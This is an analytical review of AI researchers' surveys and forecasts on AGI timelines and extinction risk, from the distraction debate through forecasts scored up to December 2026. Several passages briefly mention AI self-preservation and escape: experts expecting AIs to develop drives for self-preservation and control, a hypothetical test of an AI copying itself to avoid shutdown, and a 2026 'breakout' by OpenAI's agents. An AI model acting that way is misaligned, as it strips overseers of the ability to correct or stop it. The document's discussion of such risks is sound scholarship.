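3. If extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and lost jobs will therefore get less of all these things.
4. Extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely, whereas the other harms are already here.
5. So extinction should not be a global priority.

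They said the two aims could conflict. For example, a law against publishing models might help prevent a runaway system, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. They didn't want research on existential risk to stop, and compared it to asteroid defence, which gets some money but not much.

The fourth step is a claim about capability. Richards and colleagues thought that AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs until machines had automated the whole economy, which would take long enough to give people many chances to intervene. Without this step, the argument fails even if attention is limited, because moving money from a small danger to a much larger one is sensible. Someone who thinks that general AI is near and hard to control could accept the first three steps and conclude that present harms are the distraction.

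*Nature* made the same complaint in a June 2023 editorial, which told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. The House of Lords also said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

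Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested a version of the argument that relies on four supposed effects of talk about extinction. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT probably explains both the money and the fear.
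- **Executives dominating the debate about policy.** They are prominent, but executives in many industries have been, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down.
- **Companies steering the debate towards the future.** There is little evidence of this. Google withdrew an image generator in 2024 because its pictures of the past were inaccurate and biased, which was a very present embarrassment.
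- **Politicians writing laws about future systems.** California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claim was largely unsupported, though they allowed that there might be some trade-offs. They pointed out that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased. But attention to present harms might have grown faster without that talk. They were right to demand evidence of cause and effect from their opponents, but the trend they cited isn't such evidence either. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

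Experiments can test cause and effect directly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, preregistered their hypotheses and ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 from the United States.

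They divided the participants at random into four groups. The first read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. The second read about AI's immediate harms, the third about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in content. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

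The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the group that read nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
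|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happened (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and it goes against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold, but it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

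This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or lost jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who wanted the public to take more interest in governing AI, reached a compatible conclusion. They found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting engagement, whereas concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. Warnings that hold so little of the public's attention are unlikely to distract it much from other issues.

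However, participants could rate one harm highly without lowering their ratings of the others. Richards and colleagues were writing about people who have to choose which harms to address. A legislator has limited time, and a foundation that pays for a study of runaway AI may have to refuse one on facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public, so their results don't show how researchers, funders or lawmakers divide their time and money. Grant records and the agendas of parliamentary committees would be better evidence.

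Even when researchers have limited attention, working on existential risk need not mean working less on present harms. Bengio had spent most of his career making AI more capable, and the time he now gives to safety seems to have come mainly from that work.

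## 2024 to 2026: surveys of what researchers believe and what worries them

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether beliefs about general AI and worries about AI go together in the field beyond the three famous changes of mind. It draws on survey responses from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Researchers could also write down their biggest worry about AI. The team sorted those answers into about fifty categories and compared the worries of people who thought AGI inevitable with those of people who didn't.

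| Greatest worry | Think AGI is inevitable | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

Believers in AGI were five times as likely as non-believers to name existential risk or alignment (making AI pursue what people intend) as their top concern, but only about 5% of them did. Across the whole sample, the most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%), while only 3.4% named existential risk. Believers and non-believers differed by eight percentage points on hype and by four on existential risk or alignment.

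Believers mentioned privacy more than twice as often as other people, the opposite of what we would expect if thinking about general AI crowded out present harms. Fifty categories and five ways of dividing the researchers allow roughly 250 comparisons, of which about a dozen would pass the usual test by chance. O’Donovan and colleagues put the probability of a privacy gap this large arising by chance at 0.00002, which is small enough to survive a correction for all 250.

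Believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so many of them seem to look forward to AGI.

The word "inevitable" makes these results harder to interpret. A timeline sceptic who expects AGI in 2300 should agree that it is inevitable, while someone who thinks it could arrive next year but that governments might ban it should disagree. O'Donovan and colleagues also left AGI undefined, so two people who agreed may have meant different things by it. The share who disagreed is close to the 25% who told Etzioni in 2016 that superintelligence would never come, but the questions differ too much for a meaningful comparison.

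The survey also allowed only one worry, so a researcher who ranks extinction second to fraud looks the same in these figures as one who thinks it absurd. Of the 99,516 people the team emailed, only 7.6% started the survey and about 5.3% finished it. Respondents answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so the shares may be quite different now.

The picture is somewhat different when people can choose several worries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each picked three of 24 risks for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and dangerous capabilities in AI systems with 21.6%. Random picking would give each risk 12.5%, so even the most popular choice had only about twice the support expected by chance.

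### Too far away to worry about, but worth some concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied the beliefs behind experts' worries about AI by asking 111 experts whether they agreed with nine statements. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field defined AGI as AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

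Of these experts, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those percentages add up to 119, so at least 19% of the experts must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently dismiss AGI and still fear a catastrophe from weaker systems, as Marcus does. It is also easy to agree that other people should be concerned. Among all the experts, 43% thought that catastrophic risks were overstated, but a person can believe that and still think the risks are serious.

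Field found two clusters of answers. People with what he calls the "tool" view tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the "agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned.

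The five statements that define these clusters are about control and danger, not whether machines can become general. Field reports that believing AGI is too far away also correlated strongly with other answers. Even so, the sharpest division among his experts looks more like LeCun and Russell's quarrel over the coffee robot than a disagreement about whether AGI is possible.

Field attributes the sceptics' views to unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Only 21% of the experts he surveyed knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although it is central to Bostrom's argument. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic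 risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

Field tried to change people's minds. He gave each participant one of four short readings at random: Stuart Russell's case for worrying about alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The result gives little support to the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, though a few minutes' reading is a weak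 test of it.

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), also measured concern about AGI separately from expectations of large effects. It covers researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. Only 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for them. Yet 23% expected AI to bring revolutionary change but rejected AGI as an important concern, and 36% found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

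### Three-quarters doubt that scaling is enough

In these surveys, people who doubt that current methods will produce general AI are much easier to find than people who think it impossible. AAAI (2025) published a report by 24 experienced researchers, including Brooks, Etzioni and Russell, along with a survey that 475 people answered. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the best-known result, that 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with bodies, so the 76% may be a share of considerably fewer than 475 people.

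Field's results are similar, with only 27% of his experts agreeing that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. This is consistent with the 51% who called AGI inevitable, because a researcher can expect a new method to succeed. Many respondents to the AAAI survey apparently had such a method in mind, since nearly 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Marcus has argued roughly the same for years.

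These researchers still cared about AGI despite their doubts about scaling. According to The Decoder, 82% thought that the public should control any AGI that private companies develop, although 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. Someone could equally oppose a pause because they think current research won't lead to anything dangerous or because they are eager for AGI. When the AAAI asked about ethical challenges, 75% chose misinformation and about 59% chose privacy.

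### Where the 5% comes from

The most quoted number about researchers' fears, a 5% chance of human extinction, comes from a survey run in the autumn of 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's results from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

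Grace and colleagues got forecasts 69 years apart when they described general AI in two ways. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. Some questions gave a probability and asked for the year, while others gave a year and asked for the probability. This also affected the forecasts: machines that could do every task were 17 years away with one wording and 34 with the other.

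The answers about extinction were just as sensitive to wording. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median was 5%. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome *because people can't control advanced AI*, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. These estimates are rough impressions, but they show that many researchers don't regard the danger as negligible. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

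Most people who see a 5% chance of one harm worry more about a likelier one. This can explain why half of researchers see a 5% chance of extinction, but only 3.4% of O'Donovan's researchers put it first among their worries. When Grace and colleagues asked people to rate eleven scenarios separately, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses.

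Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI who later sat on its panel, read the survey questions and declined to answer them. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

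He is right about those questions. They cover only the chance of harm *if* general AI arrives. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of arrival at 1% and the chance of catastrophe after that at 20%. She would answer 20%, and the results would place her among the most worried people in the field, although she thinks the overall danger is 0.2%. These are therefore the wrong questions for finding out how disbelief in AGI affects worry. However, the question behind the headlines about a 5% chance of extinction was not conditional on general AI arriving. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who regretted taking part, complained that the question didn't say how AI was supposed to cause extinction, and that objection applies better here.

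Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists, whose movement puts great weight on existential risk. Grace replied that it is worth having at least one survey on whether researchers see such a risk. She and her colleagues had tried to reduce bias by inviting far more people than before. Who takes part can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the extinction question before the event began, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. Sarma and colleagues mention a possible bias in the other direction, towards researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do.

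### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes an attempt to learn whether people would still disagree about AI risk after hearing each other out, which a survey can't show. In April and May 2023, eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned about AI risk spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and all the concerned participants were specialists in the subject.

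| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction, or a severe fall in population or well-being, from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

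So these sceptics weren't sceptics about general AI. Both groups thought it very likely this century by a fairly demanding definition. Dividing each group's final risk by its chance that such AI arrives gives a rough idea of how dangerous they thought it would be:

*sceptical group: 0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%*

*concerned group: 20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%*

Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, and AI could cause a catastrophe without being this capable. But the two groups gave similar forecasts of whether powerful AI would arrive, while their estimates of the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170.

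Beliefs about capability still mattered for more advanced AI. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to go from matching people at most work to far exceeding them at everything. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need humans, and thought a machine would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage. The groups also disagreed about how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

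The median sceptic put in 80 hours of work, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap this time. The concerned group's forecast fell by five percentage points, but three of the six members who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent testers discovering that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics wanted such demonstrations because they distrusted arguments with many steps. They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the extinction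 of many large animals after humans arrived.

A low forecast didn't always mean a low priority. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. The study had 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how common any of these views is. It does show that people can agree that general AI is coming and still disagree almost completely about extinction.

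### Does belief shape worry, or worry belief?

Hinton and Bengio said they became worried because they came to expect general AI sooner. The surveys are compatible with beliefs leading to worries in this way, but also with worries leading to beliefs. For instance, someone angry about hype may reject "AGI is inevitable" because it sounds like a company's slogan. In that case, the 10% and 2% who named hype aren't evidence that a belief produced a worry, because rejecting the statement and naming hype both express the same irritation.

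Interests can shape beliefs too. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, much as tobacco companies promoted doubt about the harm from smoking. He thought most existing doubt was honest, but he expected such a campaign to work well because the subject is so uncertain and there are many sincere sceptics to quote.

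The heads of the leading laboratories have since predicted AGI instead, which attracts investors, and several signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Baum's argument may fit other companies better, or the same companies when they face a particular bill. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as Baum would predict. But they were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% versus 4%), although their employers have the most to gain from it.

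Training and employment could also produce both the belief and the worry. The AAAI's panel recalls that AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and that the field learned to avoid speculating about the future, leaving that to philosophers such as Bostrom. A researcher with this training may be embarrassed to discuss either AGI or extinction, without having reasoned from one to the other. Grace and colleagues found that people whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Few people choose where to study because of such a forecast, so something about their background probably influenced the forecast.

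Differences by employment are harder to interpret. On a five-point scale, Field's safety researchers averaged 3.57 for agreement that existing methods can produce AGI, while his academics averaged 2.40. Working on safety may have convinced the safety researchers, or they may have gone into safety because they already believed it. The survey included only about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship that funded it.

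For both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. The organisers thought this was more likely because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important news than because of conformity.

Surveys from different years give some idea of how worry changes when beliefs do. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast in AI Impacts' surveys for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median chance of extinction stayed at 5%, which isn't surprising, because the question set no deadline and a danger can come sooner without becoming more likely overall. Support for safety research should have depended more on the date, since an earlier date leaves less time to prepare, yet the share of researchers who wanted society to give such research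 a higher priority rose only slightly, to 70%. But they were comparing it with the priority it already had, which had probably grown during the year of ChatGPT and the two open letters, so the same answer may have meant support for a higher level of priority in 2023 than in 2022.

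## The forecasts scored up to December 2026

Surveys show what researchers expected of AI, and the dates for some of those expectations have now passed. Scoring a forecast requires a date and an outcome that both sides would recognise. Many well-known sceptical claims have neither. Marcus gave no date when he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, nor did Floridi when he called true AI utterly implausible.

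Judging a forecaster's probabilities also requires a fair number of results. If someone gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% chance, about one should happen, and critics shouldn't call that one a mistake.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

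| Test on which AI did better than expected | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters doubted AI more and did worse on the AI questions, but neither group did well on them. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a rule that continued the current trend.

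The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy in the tournament and their estimates of long-term risks. So although the sceptics underestimated AI, the results don't support the conclusion that people who fear extinction are better judges of the future. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, however, so a person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well they understood AI. More answers are due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

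### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

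| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
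| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most people and still guessed far too low on the first two. He thinks this was partly because he misread the curve. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two-point gain from 10% will predict 12%, when the trend leads to 20%. He had also assumed a rate of progress between the fast rate of 2024 and the slower rate before it, but the fast rate continued.

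Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so his conclusion supports his earlier view, though he also lists his own misses. "Almost everyone" may also be too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at median forecasts for the end of 2025. They were about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two tests of computer use and software repair. They were badly off only on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where they missed by 20 percentage points. Some forecasters who missed on Cybench had not extended the existing trend.

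Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, made forecasts whose calibration is easy to check. In January she chose five areas, such as logistics and game design, and in each named an easier task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. If she is calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By March her separate forecast for the length of software tasks AI could do already looked too low. In August she decided that AI had also got a paper into a top mathematics journal, which she had bet against, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

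### Open problems in mathematics

The worst forecasting error on record is probably in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey question about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. He later estimated a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027.

In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although formally validating the result could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean,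 a language that lets a computer check every step. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The median researcher expected to wait thirty years for something that took less than two. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. When he did so in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

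Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof doesn't show what a machine would do without guidance. It does refute the view that language models can only recombine proofs people have already written.

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, started a thread mocking inflated predictions about AI, which led to a wager. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that by August 2026 he had conceded that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

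In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) revised his claim from a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He still thinks that was probably true when he wrote it. He had suspected that language models were the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but he dropped that explanation because of the mathematics. On 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament, including first. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, so he has an interest in their success, but the leaderboard is public.

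Like many sceptics, he describes today's failures correctly but makes the mistake of attributing them to a permanent defect when a temporary one would be enough to explain them.

### Chollet's grids

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to design a test that couldn't be passed by memorisation. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, consists of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

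Five years later, OpenAI's GPT-4o could still solve only about 5% of them. Then in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet accepted this as a real advance but denied that o3 was general AI, and he forecast that it might score below 30% on the next version of the test. His forecast proved correct when the second version came out in March 2025 and o3 solved about 3% of it.

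The best models improved much faster on that version, passing 50% in December 2025 and reaching about 85% in February 2026, less than a year after its release. A third version came out in March 2026. It consists of small games that come without instructions, and the leading models initially scored below 1%.

Chollet said from the start that passing one version of his benchmark wouldn't prove generality, and each new version did contain tasks that the models of the time couldn't do. Both facts count against the charge that he moved the goalposts. His forecast about o3 is among the best that any method sceptic has made. But the first gap lasted five years and the second lasted one, which is a problem for anyone who takes comfort from such gaps.

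### Brooks's dates

Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and promised to score it every year until 2050. Few people on either side of the argument have subjected their forecasts to this much checking. He concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic.

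Most of the forecasts take the form "no earlier than" a given date. Brooks expected no robot that could help old people wash, use the toilet and get in and out of bed before 2028, no generally available dexterous robot hands before 2030, and no robot that seemed as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks explains that by the middle of 2026 he had settled every forecast dated before 2030. He settled seven of them early because he saw no chance the events would happen in time.

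A "no earlier than" forecast is right if the event comes late or never comes, so a cautious forecaster can score well with such forecasts. The choice of subjects also affects the score. None of the AI forecasts on Brooks's 2018 list was about mathematics or programming, where AI went on to advance fastest. He did predict that a "next big thing" would arrive in AI between 2023 and 2027, and language models became one in 2023, though he admits he had no idea what it would be.

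At least one of Brooks's predictions looks wrong. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, appears to offer this already. Brooks objects that Waymo's remote staff advise the cars in uncertain situations, and that it pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. In December 2025 a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights, and so many cars sent requests for human confirmation at once that they blocked junctions. He is right that people still do part of the work, but passengers would probably call a taxi driverless if nobody was in the driver's seat.

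### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 Oren Etzioni proposed warning signs that general AI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post from the time, lists four. The signs had no dates, so they aren't forecasts, but they can still be scored on whether they would have given a clear warning.

- **Limited versions of the Turing test.** One kind is the Winograd schema, a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" is. Researchers at Etzioni's own institute had already reported a model that got 90% of the original set right in 2019, so this canary was in poor health when he pointed to it.
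- **Fully self-driving cars.** Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, but with the human help that Brooks describes.
- **AI doctors.** Many people ask AI for medical advice, but human doctors still treat patients.
- **Automatic formulation of learning problems.** In 2020 people decided what a system should learn, from which data, and what counted as success. AI agents now design and run some experiments themselves, though people usually still set the goal.

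One of Etzioni's four signs has clearly occurred, and the other three have partly occurred. The signs develop gradually, so people can argue for years about whether, for example, a self-driving car that relies on remote human helpers counts. Anyone who plans to start preparing when the signs appear needs to decide beforehand how far a sign must develop to count.

Etzioni remains unconvinced that machines are about to escape control. *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026) describes his October 2026 debate with Max Tegmark, in which they disagreed about whether the summer's breakout by OpenAI's agents was a case of rogue AI or human error. But they agreed that companies won't regulate themselves adequately and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

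### Marcus's wagers

Marcus has tried harder than most critics to get his opponents to commit to dates. In 2022 Elon Musk suggested that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence* reports that Marcus challenged him to a $100,000 bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) soon raised the stake to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus proposed five tests, including following the plot of a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk would win if AI could pass three of them by 2029. Musk didn't take the bet.

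In April 2024 Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars that he was wrong. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* describes how an investor then offered to raise the bet to ten million. Musk didn't respond, and no such AI existed by the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Marcus offered to bet another million.

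At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, who had recently left his job as a policy researcher at OpenAI, accepted a bet, wagering that AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. An ordinary person could do some of them, such as summarising a new film without inventing anything, but others are far beyond most people, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book or making a Nobel-quality discovery with little or no human help.

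On 2 September, Marcus (2026), who is a party to the bet, put the number of tasks solved so far at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. That count now looks too low. One task is to turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and a system that can write the Riemann proof in Lean and then shorten it by more than 99% must be at least close to doing that. The proof might also qualify as the great discovery, unless the judges think Alpöge helped too much. But Brundage needs eight tasks and has a little over a year left, so Marcus could still win even if the count was wrong.

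Despite his doubts about AI, Gary Marcus worries about its dangers. Nora Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that in October he predicted loss of life from AI and said the White House was leaving infrastructure exposed by letting companies police themselves.

### Dates that enthusiasts missed

Enthusiasts have predicted advances in AI too early since the field began. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected people to substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

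The website also lists a forecast by I. J. Good, which is a little unfair to him. He wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "more probably than not" arrive in the twentieth century, and forecasts made at slightly better than even odds should fail nearly half the time. The site lists failed and still-open forecasts but none that came true, so readers can't use it to tell how often enthusiasts' forecasts fail.

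AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successes too. Of the five forecasts settled by August, one was correct, the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four misses were Musk's forecast for 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, Anthropic head Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. The Ledger covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably rasher than average.

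These errors differ a lot in size. Simon's date was more than forty years too early, a larger error than the survey's on mathematics. Many recent forecasts by company leaders have missed by months. A planner would much rather rely on a forecast that is six months early than on one that is thirty years late, but an investor who borrowed money based on the early forecast might disagree.

Some newer forecasts can't be scored yet. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in November 2026 that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligence may come as early as 2027. Patel's forecast will be wrong if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2030, but a year without a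 takeover wouldn't prove Christiano wrong, because he only said it could happen.

### Epoch's own work

Benchmark scores are the enthusiasts' best evidence, but a test that Epoch AI published in November 2026 gives good reason to be cautious about them. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score almost the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

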